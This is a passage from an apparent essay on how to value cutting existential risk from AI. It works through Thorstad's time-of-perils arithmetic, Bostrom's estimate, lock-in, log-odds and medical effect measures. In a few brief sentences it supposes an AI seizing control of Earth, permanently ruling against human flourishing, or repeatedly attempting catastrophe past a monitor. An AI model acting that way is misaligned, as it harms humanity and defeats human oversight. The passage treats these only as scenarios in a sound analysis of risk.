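
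If s is 0.1%, this comes to 999v, or roughly another 100,000 years of civilisation on average.

Now suppose that a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk. It makes the difference between extinction and survival with probability fr. When it does, humanity gains in two ways:

- It gets this century for certain, the next with probability 1 − r, and so on through the dangerous period. These centuries add up to v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r.
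- It may reach the safe future, but only if it also survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. This is worth (1 − r)^(N−1) V_SAFE.

Multiplying both by fr gives the value of the programme:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE.

The first term is always smaller than fv, the programme's value if the risk stayed at r for ever. Any large value must therefore come from the second term. The table gives Thorstad's results for a programme that cuts a 20% risk by a tenth.

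| Post-peril risk | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

With two dangerous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, the programme is worth as much as 16 centuries like this one. With fifty dangerous centuries, it is worth only a tenth as much as a century like this one at all three levels of post-peril risk, because humanity has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving that long.

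Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and good reason to spend heavily on safety. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and would do better to make the remaining time pleasant.

### When higher risk makes a cut more valuable

With only one dangerous century, the formula simplifies to frv/s, the same as the earlier result for a later risk that differs from this century's. Unlike in the Simple Model, a given relative reduction is then worth more when r is higher, and a given absolute reduction is worth the same whatever r is.

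With several dangerous centuries, higher risk has two opposing effects. The programme achieves its main benefit only if this century would otherwise have ended in catastrophe and the other N − 1 dangerous centuries do not. Raising r makes the first condition more likely and the second less likely. For a relative reduction, the main term is proportional to r(1 − r)^(N−1), whose slope is

(1 − r)^(N−2) (1 − Nr).

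The slope is positive when r is below 1/N and negative when r is above 1/N, so the main term peaks at r = 1/N. The next table applies the full formula to a programme that removes a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a post-peril risk of 0.1%.

| Risk per dangerous century | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2v | 2.0v | 1.9v | 1.7v | 0.8v |
| 10% | 10v | 9.0v | 6.6v | 3.9v | 0.2v |
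| 20% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 50% | 50v | 25v | 3.2v | 0.2v | 0.1v |

Someone who expects two dangerous centuries should value the programme more as their estimate of the risk rises, up to 50%. If they expect ten, they should value it most when they estimate the risk at 10%, and much less at 50%.

If there is more than one dangerous century, an absolute reduction of one percentage point is always worth less when r is higher. With five dangerous centuries, it is worth 9.3v when r is 2%, 4.1v when r is 20% and 0.6v when r is 50%.

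In these results, r is the risk in every dangerous century. If the estimated risk rises for this century alone, a relative reduction becomes more valuable whatever N is.

### What the fall from 10% to 9% is worth

The AI programme lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 10% to 9% in every row of the table below. In the first three rows, AI is the only existential risk this century. The other rows add a 10% background risk, so the total risk starts at 20%.

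| Total risk this century | Risk in later centuries | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% for ever | 0.1v |
| 10% | 1% | 1v |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10v |
| 20% | 20% for one more century, then 0.1% | 8v |
| 20% | 20% for nine more centuries, then 0.1% | 1.4v |
| 20% | 20% for ever | 0.05v |

The largest value is 200 times the smallest, although the absolute and relative reductions in AI risk are the same in every row. A donor cannot determine which row is correct from information about this century's risk alone.

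All of these figures also depend on the programme preventing catastrophes rather than postponing them. If it only moved one percentage point of risk from this century to the next, it would give a 1% chance of one extra century, worth 0.01v. A law that delayed a dangerous AI system from 2095 to 2105 without making it safer would do even less good, although it would still lower the risk of catastrophe before 2100.

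### A millionth of a percentage point

In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by "one-millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred million lives. He assumed that a billion people would live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which gives 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, and 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ is 10⁸, or a hundred million.

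Thorstad objects that the multiplication works only if the 10⁻⁸ is an absolute reduction in cumulative risk over the whole billion years. A programme that gets humanity through this century does not secure the other ten million centuries. At a constant risk of r per century, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r has to be about

ln(10⁸) / 10⁷ = 18.4 / 10⁷,

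or 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad's working paper prints 1.6 in a million, at which the chance of survival would be about 1 in 9 million rather than 1 in 100 million. The slip makes no difference to the argument.) Many people who work on existential risk estimate it at 15% to 20% this century, about 100,000 times higher. So what looks like a tiny reduction in cumulative risk may require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, sustained for longer than complex animals have existed.

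The calculation is correct for a constant risk, but the conclusion depends on that assumption. The commenter Dan_Keys pointed this out in July 2023 under *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023), a blog version of the argument. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the rest of the billion years. The chance of surviving both periods is one in a million. Raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01%, a relative gain of 1%, is enough to add 10⁻⁸ to the total, even if the later risk stays the same.

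The AI programme would do slightly better than this. It raises the chance of surviving this century from 90% to 91%, a relative gain of 1.1%. If it leaves later risks unchanged, it raises the chance of surviving any longer period by the same proportion, so a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years would grow by 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. By Bostrom's arithmetic, that is worth about 110 million lives. But if the risk stayed at 10% per century forever, the chance of lasting a billion years would be so close to zero that raising it by 1.1% would add practically nothing.

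Thorstad answered that anyone who thinks humanity already has a better than 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years is making a strong claim about future risk and should argue for it. That is fair, though Keys had shown that the claim does not need to be very optimistic. It can hold even if the chance of extinction within a thousand years is 99%, which is more pessimistic than almost any published forecast.

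Thorstad also pointed out that a future with its risk concentrated early is worth less than one with the same cumulative risk spread evenly. But concentrating the risk makes early prevention more valuable. If a total risk of 20% over ten centuries falls entirely in the first century, the ten centuries are worth 8v in expectation, compared with 8.9v if the risk is spread evenly. Removing a tenth of the first century's risk is worth 0.2v in the first case and 0.02v in the second.

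Joe Benton, another commenter on the blog post, proposed ten dangerous centuries followed by a much safer period, and considered a relative cut of one part in 100 million in this century's risk. If the risk is 20% in each of the ten centuries and humanity then gets all of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, this cut saves 2.7 million lives in expectation. Benton then divided the result by 20 to allow for doubt about the model, which would leave about 130,000. That is far below Bostrom's hundred million, but still many lives for such a small change.

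Bostrom's figure is best read as the value of a given gain in the chance of lasting a billion years. It doesn't measure how hard that gain is to achieve, and people today can directly change only the early part of the risk. The effect of later risk is easier to see over a shorter horizon. If the risk stays at 10% per century, the AI programme lowers the cumulative risk over a thousand years by about 0.4 percentage points. If the risk drops to 0.1% per century after this one, the programme lowers the cumulative risk from 10.8% to 9.8%, almost the full percentage point by which it lowers this century's risk.

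### How long a reduction lasts

A programme can also affect later risk itself, if its effects persist. *High risk, low reward* considers the extreme case of a relative reduction f in every century from now on. In a world of constant risk, this is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

If the AI programme permanently held the risk at 9% instead of 10%, it would be worth 1.1v, eleven times as much as a reduction that lasted one century. That is still only about a ninth of what the one-century reduction would be worth if the risk then fell to 0.1% for other reasons. Even permanently cutting a constant 20% risk by 90%, to 2%, is worth only 45v.

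*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report by Muñoz Morán for Rethink Priorities, models the more realistic cases in between. Its model uses yearly steps instead of centuries, so it can include short-lived effects, such as those of a law that the next government repeals. In one example, the risk of extinction is 0.22% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's.

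The main results are for a much smaller action, one that removes 0.01% of the risk. Muñoz Morán calls this "one basis point", but the reduction is relative. At the annual risk in the worked example, removing 0.01% of the risk for five years lowers the probability of extinction by about a hundredth of a basis point in the usual, absolute sense.

The table converts some of the results into days, where one day means a day of life for everyone in a world like today's. The last column is for a scenario with two separate dangerous periods, which Muñoz Morán calls "great filters".

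| How long the effect lasts | Constant risk | One time of perils | Two great filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04 days | 0.6 days | 0.5 days |
| 5 years | 0.2 days | 3.2 days | 2.7 days |
| 50 years | 1.7 days | 32 days | 26 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days | 62 days |
| 2,000 years | 16 days | 114 days | 140 days |

In a time of perils, a risk reduction that lasts 50 years is worth ten times as much as one that lasts 5. One that lasts 500 years is worth only a little more than twice as much as one that lasts 50, presumably because the dangerous period ends and leaves little risk to remove. A reduction that lasts 2,000 years is worth more with two filters than with one, probably because it is still in effect when the second arrives.

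The gap between the first two columns is far larger if later centuries are worth more than this one. For an effect that lasts five years, a time of perils raises the value about 18-fold if every year is worth the same, and about 160,000-fold if value grows with the cube of time.

Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions lower risk for more than 50 years, because political and technological change erodes their effects and somebody else would often have done something similar later. If a government passes a safety law this year that another government would have passed in five years anyway, the first law makes a difference for only five years, even if it stays in force for a century. Nobody has measured how long AI safety work keeps lowering risk, so this is still a hypothesis.

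The 10%-to-9% claim covers a whole century, so it matters how long the programme's effect lasts. If the AI risk is spread evenly over the century and the programme cuts it by a tenth for only five years, the century's risk falls from 10% to about 9.95%. If nearly all the risk comes in those five years, as it might if people build the first very capable systems soon, the same programme lowers the century's risk by nearly a full percentage point. A short-lived effect is therefore a much smaller drawback for someone who expects the danger to arrive soon and pass quickly.

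### Could AI end the dangerous period?

Thorstad considers three ways in which humanity might become safe, and finds the case for each of them inconclusive.

One argument for expecting risk to fall is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire "civilizational virtues" such as patience and unity. In reply, Thorstad roughly estimates how much unity would help. A world government would care about twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population does now, so it might take extinction up to twenty times as seriously. But the time of perils hypothesis typically requires risk to fall by a much larger factor.

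Growing wealth may also make society safer. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people grow richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose, so they move workers and researchers into safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that most pessimists think the danger comes from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can create dangers too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Aschenbrenner's model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, but each country has an incentive to let others pay.

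The third possibility is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. An AI system that had taken control of Earth could probably reach Mars too. Settlements around distant stars would be much safer, but they may be millennia away. If the total risk stayed at 20% per century for the twenty centuries it took to build them and then fell to 0.1% per century, the AI programme would be worth only 0.2v.

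These are good reasons not to assume lasting safety, but *High risk, low reward* doesn't examine the argument that matters most here, which is that advanced AI might end the time of perils. It could do so, for instance, by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but sets it aside as too complicated for the paper.

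Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AI could produce this kind of stability. They say artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. The October 2022 version, *AGI and Lock-in*, lists reasons past institutions have failed to last, including foreign intervention, ageing and death. AI systems do not age and can keep exact copies of their instructions.

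An institution with an even chance of lasting a million years faces a risk of about 0.007% per century. If humanity's survival were equally secure from next century onwards, the AI programme would be worth about 144v. A locked-in institution of this kind would also solve a coordination problem between generations that Thorstad raises, because it could force all later generations to be careful. Suppose the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. About 100,000 later generations would then have to face no risk to bring the average down to the target. Each of them would bear only a small part of the harm of extinction, and none could punish its successors for being careless.

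Stability could also force people to live under a tyranny. The argument of Finnveden and colleagues covers a wide variety of values, many of which would be bad for people. Permanent rule by a cruel regime, or by an AI with goals that conflict with human flourishing, would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Stability therefore makes survival more valuable only to the extent that the values that last are good.

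AI could also prolong the danger. Thorstad argues that if the present is dangerous because of new technology, more powerful technology should make the future even more dangerous. AI that speeds up research would bring both new weapons and new defences sooner. Even if humanity survives the arrival of AI, it may face other filters. Muñoz Morán mentions the death of the sun and an encounter with hostile aliens.

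In the table above, a second filter, or dangerous period, lowers the value of most actions by less than a fifth. Danger that keeps returning can reduce it far more. Suppose that after this century the risk is 0.1% in nine centuries out of every ten and 20% in the tenth. The AI programme is then worth about 0.5v, compared with 10v if the risk stays at 0.1%. The programme would be very valuable only if AI stopped the danger from returning as well as ending the present danger.

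### A modest chance of lasting safety

Nobody can show that AI will make humanity permanently safe, but some writers argue that even a small chance of this makes lowering risk now very valuable. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made this argument in December 2025 in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and, if it is, a 10% chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, avoids all others until it reaches that level. Preventing the first catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be worth if safety were certain to follow. But if the safe future could contain trillions of times as many people as are alive today, a hundredth of its value is still enormous.

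How well this works depends on how low the risk eventually falls. In the running case with a post-peril risk of 0.1%, dividing 10v by 100 leaves 0.1v, which is no better than the value under constant risk. The table gives the value of lowering this century's risk from 10% to 9%, assuming that risk either falls to the level shown from next century onwards or stays at 10% for ever.

| Chance of lasting safety | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 1 in 100,000 | Later risk 1 in 10 million |
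|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1v | 100v | 10,000v |
| 1% | 0.2v | 10v | 1,000v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1v | 0.2v | 10v |
| 1 in a million | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.2v |

A 1% chance of the sort of safety in the left-hand column only doubles the value of the programme, while the same chance of the sort in the right-hand column, where humanity lasts a billion years on average, multiplies it by 10,000. The reply therefore succeeds only if a very strong form of the hypothesis has at least a modest probability.

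Thorstad disputes this point in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), responding to Bentham's Bulldog and the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who had argued that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. The versions of the hypothesis behind the largest estimates usually combine four claims: existential risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and it will then stay low without exception for a million years or more. Thorstad sees no reason to start by giving this combination a probability of 1%, or even 1 in 100,000. People can invent any number of dramatic stories about the far future, and most of them cannot be true together, so most must have tiny probabilities, and giving one a higher probability requires evidence.

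He also warns against using the same reply repeatedly. Conceding that lasting safety has only a 1% chance reduces the estimated value by a factor of 100. Similar concessions about how many people will live in the future and whether the ethical theory is correct multiply that reduction, and together they can shrink even an astronomical estimate to an ordinary one.

In a comment on the post, Yetter-Chappell objects to placing the whole burden of proof on one side, since reasonable people start with different views of what is plausible. Yetter-Chappell finds it just as extreme to treat lasting safety as almost impossible. According to the comment, Thorstad has called the idea that superintelligent AI might radically improve safety "gag-inducingly counterintuitive". Yetter-Chappell attributes this reaction to a failure of imagination.

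As the table shows, the AI programme can have considerable value even if lasting safety is unlikely. But the probability cannot stay at 1% as the claim about later risk grows stronger, and the programme's value depends on how fast that probability falls. If safety that lasts ten times as long is always ten times less likely, each further step adds nothing to the programme's value. If it is only three times less likely, each step makes the programme about three times as valuable, and the longest futures account for most of that value. Bentham's Bulldog argues that probabilities are unlikely to fall in exact proportion to the stakes, and that any real doubt about whether they do leaves the expected value very high. A commenter on the essay replies that in ordinary life the expected payoff often declines as the offer gets bigger. Lasting institutions of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe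 give some reason to expect a slow fall, since a system that can stay stable for a million years may well last ten million. However, this argument relies on a mechanism that nobody has observed at work.

Another commenter notices that the reply has changed the case for reducing AI risk by adding the claim that AI, used well, could remove most other dangers. Anyone who accepts this claim should care about how a programme lowers the risk as well as by how much. Suppose AI and everything else each pose a 10% risk this century. A perfectly effective, permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would lower the total from 20% to 10%, ten times the reduction that the AI programme achieves. If the other 10% then recurred every century, the future would be worth 9v. Without the ban, it would be worth 800v if the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, and 4v if the risk stayed at 20%. On these made-up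 numbers, the ban lowers the expected value of the future if the chance that AI brings lasting safety is above about 0.6%. A temporary pause that gave researchers time to make AI safer could still be worthwhile, because it would not rule out that safer future.

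## Measures that hold steady when the starting risk is disputed

A donor who thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is 1% or 50% can't directly use the claim that a programme lowers it from 10% to 9%, and has to work out what the programme would do from a different starting point. Doctors face the same problem when a patient is much healthier or sicker than the people in a trial. They usually assume, as with statins, that the relative reduction stays the same.

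### Relative effects across trials

*Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) compares two groups of patients from older research on drugs for high blood pressure. The drugs lowered the five-year risk of stroke from 20% to about 12% in the group at moderate risk, and from 1.5% to about 0.9% in the group at mild risk. The absolute reductions differed widely (8 and 0.6 percentage points), as did the numbers needed to treat (13 and 167). But the risk ratio, the risk after treatment divided by the baseline risk, was 0.6 in both groups, which is a relative reduction of 40%.

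Huitfeldt (2022) notes in *Mindel C. Sheps* that Cochrane's handbook and the GRADE guidelines, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, both tell doctors to combine a relative effect with the patient's own baseline risk. *Benefits and harms of antihypertensive treatment*, which draws on 5.5 million health records, does this for blood pressure drugs by applying relative effects from randomised trials to each patient's predicted risk. Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2013) point out in *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* that absolute reductions will almost certainly differ between trials with different lengths of follow-up, because more people fall ill in a longer trial.

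Several large comparisons of published trials support the practice. *Heterogeneity and statistical significance in meta-analysis* (2000) examined 125 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. Absolute reductions usually varied more from trial to trial than odds ratios, which are relative measures that compare odds instead of probabilities. Both often varied by more than chance would explain. *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (2002) reached the same conclusion from 551 reviews and found no average difference in variation between risk ratios and odds ratios. Furukawa, Guyatt and Griffith (2002) looked at how well each measure agreed across different baseline risks. The rate was at least 82% for odds ratios and for one common type of risk ratio, but only 54% to 65% for absolute reductions.

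The largest comparison, *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022), covers 64,929 Cochrane meta-analyses. It uses I², the percentage of the variation between trials that reflects real differences rather than chance. I² was noticeably higher for absolute reductions than for relative measures in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and noticeably lower in 10% to 15%. Relative measures are therefore steadier on average, but many treatments are exceptions.

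One exception is icosapent ethyl, a heart drug made from fish oil. *Effects of icosapent ethyl according to baseline residual risk* reports that the drug cut the rate of major heart problems by about 40% in patients whose five-year risk was below 10%, but by only about 20% in patients whose risk was 20% or more. A doctor who applied one average figure to everyone would have understated the relative reduction for the lower-risk patients and overstated it for the higher-risk ones. The absolute benefit still grew with baseline risk, but more slowly than a constant relative reduction would predict.

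Some statisticians doubt that relative measures are really steadier, even on average. Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele imagine a treatment that does nothing in one population and raises the chance of recovery from 27% to 46% in another (*Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*). Its effect differs between the populations on any scale. With 75 people in each group, a standard test would detect the difference 47% of the time using absolute effects, but 35% of the time using odds ratios. Relative measures could therefore look steadier only because tests are less likely to detect their variation.

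That is a good reason to distrust comparisons that count test results, but it is a weaker objection to another finding in *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis*. In 114 further meta-analyses, treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome had their largest absolute benefits in the trials with the highest baseline risks, as expected if the relative reduction were roughly constant.

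### Risk ratios or odds ratios

*The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* recommends that medical researchers replace risk ratios with odds ratios, and convert back only to help readers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats the main mathematical argument for this, which is that a risk ratio has an upper limit. Something that triples a 20% risk can't also triple a 40% risk, because the result would be 120%. An odds ratio never produces an impossible probability. This argument matters less for treatments that lower risk, since any risk can be cut by a tenth.

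It also shows only that odds ratios could stay constant. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, similarly argues that the theoretical case for relative measures being steadier than absolute ones describes a convenient mathematical property but doesn't establish that real effects stay the same.

*Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found at least a moderate correlation between odds ratio and baseline risk in nearly half of 40,243 Cochrane meta-analyses. Trials with low baselines tended to have high odds ratios. Some of this correlation is probably an artefact. If a trial's untreated patients happen to do well, its measured baseline will be low and its odds ratio will be high as a result. Many of the meta-analyses were also small, and with as few as three trials a strong correlation often appears by chance. *Modeling the Role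 of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis* (Tran and Guolo, 2025) offers a method that corrects for errors in the measured baseline.

A year later, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (Xiao, Chu and colleagues, 2021) compared both measures in 20,198 meta-analyses and concluded that neither is portable everywhere. It recommends reporting how the effect changes with baseline risk.

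### Log-odds

Some people who work on AI safety prefer to measure progress in log-odds. A 10% risk, for example, has odds of 1 to 9, and its log-odds are the logarithm of 1/9. If the logarithm has base 2, the unit is the bit, and lowering a risk by one bit means halving its odds:

- 90% falls to 82%
- 50% falls to 33%
- 10% falls to 5.3%
- 1% falls to 0.5%

Reducing the log-odds of catastrophe by one bit roughly halves the risk when the risk is low. When the risk is 90%, the same reduction nearly doubles the chance of survival, from 10% to 18%. A change in log-odds therefore behaves like a relative reduction in risk when the risk is low, and like a relative gain in survival when the risk is high.

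In 2022, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that people in the field should try to raise the log-odds of humanity's survival, which he called "dignity". He thought the chance of survival was so low that doubling it would still leave it at 0% after rounding. Work that doubled it would therefore barely change the percentage, but would raise the log-odds by about one bit.

In the discussion that followed, a more optimistic researcher gave a different reason to like the measure. Suppose one person puts the risk at 20% and another puts it at 99%, and both think that solving a certain technical problem would be a huge success. The first might then lower their estimate to 10%, and the second to 98%. The relative reductions are 50% and 1%, so the two seem to disagree about how much the solution helps. In log-odds, the reductions are 1.17 bits and 1.01 bits, so they nearly agree about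 how much it helps, even though they disagree about how much danger humanity is in.

Similarly, learning the first digit of a lock's combination makes a person ten times as likely to guess the whole combination, a gain of about 3.3 bits, whether the lock has three dials or ten. People who disagree about the number of dials can still agree about the value of the clue.

Reductions in log-odds can also be added together. The programme that takes the risk from 10% to 9% multiplies the odds by 0.89, which lowers the log-odds by about 0.17 bits. Six successive programmes of that size would lower them by about one bit in total, taking the risk from 10% to about 5.2%.

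### The programme at other baselines

To carry the programme to a different baseline, someone has to choose a measure and hold it constant. If p is the new baseline, the risk after the programme is:

- p − 0.01, for the same absolute reduction
- 0.9p, for the same relative reduction
- 0.89p / (1 − p + 0.89p), for the same odds ratio
- 1 − 1.011(1 − p), for the same survival ratio

The survival ratio is the probability of survival with the programme divided by the probability without it, here 91% / 90%, or 1.011. The odds ratio is the risk ratio divided by the survival ratio (0.9 / 1.011 = 0.89), so it reflects the changes in both the chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding one.

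| Baseline risk | Same absolute reduction | Same relative reduction | Same odds ratio | Same survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.89% | impossible |
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 25% | 24% | 22.5% | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 49% | 45% | 47.1% | 49.4% |
| 90% | 89% | 81% | 88.9% | 89.9% |

At a baseline risk of 90%, the programme lowers risk by 9 percentage points if the relative reduction stays constant, but by only about 0.1 points if the survival ratio stays constant. The same research report could therefore justify a very pessimistic donor in giving either a large grant or almost nothing.

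For people who put the risk at 25% or lower, the relative reduction and the odds ratio give nearly the same result, so they can ignore the long debate over which to use. It still matters to them whether a reduction is stated as a share of the risk or as a fixed number of percentage points.

Cochrane warns reviewers about the same problem. A risk ratio and an odds ratio predict similar benefits for a patient whose baseline risk is close to the typical baseline in the trials, but the predictions differ more as the patient's baseline moves away from it.

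### Which mechanism each measure assumes

Assuming that a measure stays the same whatever the starting risk is a claim about how the programme works. The Canadian physician and statistician Mindel Sheps made this argument about medicine in 1958. She recommended comparing the numbers of dead for a treatment that prevents deaths, because the treatment acts on people who would otherwise die. For something harmful, such as smoking, she recommended comparing the numbers of living, because smoking acts on people who would otherwise survive.

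Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) turned this into a causal model in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*. For example, a vaccine might always work against one strain of a virus and never against another. If the first strain causes 40% of infections in every town, the vaccine prevents 40% of cases in each, however common the disease is, so the risk ratio is constant.

A person who plays Russian roulette once, with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, multiplies their chance of survival by 5/6, whatever other dangers they face. If their risk from everything else is 1%, playing raises it to 17.5%, and if it is 50%, playing raises it to 58.3%. The risk ratio therefore falls from 17.5 to about 1.2 as the starting risk rises, while the survival ratio stays at 5/6. Colnet and colleagues use a roulette model of this kind, and they also prove that for every measure there is some model in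 which it captures the treatment's effect.

AI safety work could resemble either example. A final check that stops one would-be catastrophe in ten acts like the vaccine. Work that closes one independent route to catastrophe is like persuading someone not to play roulette. If closing the route lowers the total risk from 10% to 9%, that route had a 1.1% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. Someone who puts the total at 50% because they think the other routes are much more dangerous should expect the same work to lower it to 49.4%. Someone who puts the total at 1% can't also believe that one route has a 1.1% chance, so the table marks that entry as impossible.

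Medical researchers have a reason to favour the vaccine picture for treatments that lower risk. Huitfeldt finds it hard to think of a biological example in which certain people always fall ill unless they take a particular drug, and suggests that evolution may explain this. Our ancestors had no modern medicine, so a trait that made people depend on it would have killed its carriers long ago. No similar process keeps AI systems free of flaws that cause disaster whenever a particular safeguard is missing. The usual medical preference for risk ratios is therefore weaker evidence for AI than one would expect from the number of trials behind it.

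A third picture supports log-odds. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its safety research, q, exceeds an unknown threshold, t, and that the uncertainty about quality follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly fatter tails. If m is the expected quality and s measures the spread, then

ln(probability of survival / probability of catastrophe) = (m − t) / s.

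If the distribution is logistic, research that raises m by a fixed amount adds the same log-odds wherever the threshold t is, so an optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about t should agree on the number of bits. Other distributions give somewhat different results. With a normal distribution, research that lowers a 50% risk to 33% would lower a 99% risk to 97.1%, compared with 98.0% under the logistic curve.

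Small details of the mechanism can also change the answer. Suppose an AI system may make many attempts at something catastrophic, and a monitor has a one in ten chance of stopping each attempt. If the risk starts at 10%, it falls to about 9%. If it starts at 90%, because there are many attempts or each is likely to succeed, it falls only to about 87%, since an AI that fails once can still succeed later. The monitor therefore reduces the risk by about a tenth only when the risk starts low, even though it stops the same share of attempts in both cases.

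Unlike doctors, AI researchers can't run trials on the outcome that matters, so nobody knows which measure stays constant. They could test a safeguard on several AI models that misbehave at different rates and see whether it removes a constant share of the misbehaviour. That would be useful evidence, although a safeguard that works on frequent minor failures might not work on a rare and deliberate one.

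A donor's baseline also differs from a patient's in where it comes from. A patient may have a high risk simply because of age, whereas a donor who puts AI risk at 90% usually has a theory about why AI is so dangerous. If the theory is that current safety methods don't work on very capable systems, the donor should also doubt that the programme would remove a tenth of the risk, and no choice of measure can settle that disagreement.

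### When people disagree about other risks

Donors may agree that AI risk is 10% but disagree about the size of other risks to civilisation. The survival ratio has a clear advantage here because, if the risks are independent, it stays the same whatever the other risks are. The separate chances of survival multiply, so raising the chance of surviving AI from 90% to 91% multiplies the total chance of survival by 1.011.

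| Risk from everything else | Total risk before and after | Absolute reduction | Reduction in log-odds | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% → 9% | 1 point | 0.17 bits | 1.011 |
| 20% | 28% → 27.2% | 0.8 points | 0.06 bits | 1.011 |
| 80% | 82% → 81.8% | 0.2 points | 0.02 bits | 1.011 |

Log-odds work poorly in this comparison, even though they suited the dispute about AI risk itself, because reducing AI risk by one bit does not reduce total risk by one bit.

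One example, from an online discussion of grant-making, is a project that completely removes a 1% risk. If humanity faces no other risks, the total falls from 1% to zero, a reduction of 100 basis points. If the other risks add up to 99%, the total falls from 99.01% to 99%, a reduction of 1 basis point. The survival ratio is 1.01 in both cases, but a funder who pays a fixed price per basis point would offer a hundred times as much in the first case for identical work.

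The funder shouldn't necessarily pay the same in both cases. In the second, the project has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the difference between survival and catastrophe, because something else will probably kill the people it saves. Specialists can conveniently use the survival ratio to report their own part of the problem, but a funder then has to multiply by an estimate of the chance of surviving everything else.

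The calculation also depends on the risks being independent. If the same political failures that make an AI catastrophe likely also make nuclear war likely, many of the futures in which the programme prevents an AI catastrophe would still end in nuclear war, and the true survival ratio would be below 1.011.

### Bits and value

People who agree on how many bits an intervention is worth may still disagree about whether to fund it. One bit removes 17 percentage points from a 50% risk, 8 from a 90% risk and half a point from a 1% risk. The two researchers agreed that a technical solution was worth about one bit, but the optimist gave it a 10 in 100 chance of saving the world and the pessimist gave it 1 in 100.

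Treating bits as the goal can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give it a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second plan is better, since its overall chance is 0.55%. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone maximising average log-odds would choose the first.

When a commenter raised this problem, Yudkowsky compared his measure to betting a fraction of one's money at a time. The measure suits people who are far from success and expect many more chances to make small gains, but the real aim is still to raise the probability of survival.

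Uncertainty about the baseline causes a related difficulty. Suppose a donor thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, which averages to 50%, and that a project would lower it by one bit either way. The risk would fall to 5.3% or 81.8%, which averages to 43.5%. A fall from 50% to 43.5% is only 0.37 bits. Absolute and relative reductions don't have this problem. For example, a project that removes a tenth of the risk in both cases also removes a tenth of the average. Statisticians call such measures collapsible, and Xiao and colleagues say one of their main reasons for not adopting the odds ratio is that it isn't collapsible.

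Log-odds are also hard to read. Cochrane considers the odds ratio the hardest of the common measures to understand, and notes that many authors have mistaken it for a risk ratio. If a treatment doubles the odds of an outcome that starts at 20%, for example, the risk rises to 33%, not 40%. The mistake gets worse as the risk rises. Someone who reads that a project "halves the odds" of a catastrophe they consider 90% likely may think the risk falls to 45%, when it actually falls to 82%. And cutting a risk from 99.5% to 96% is a three-bit reduction, which can sound impressive even though it leaves humanity with only a 4% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

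## Cost-effectiveness estimates for AI risk reduction
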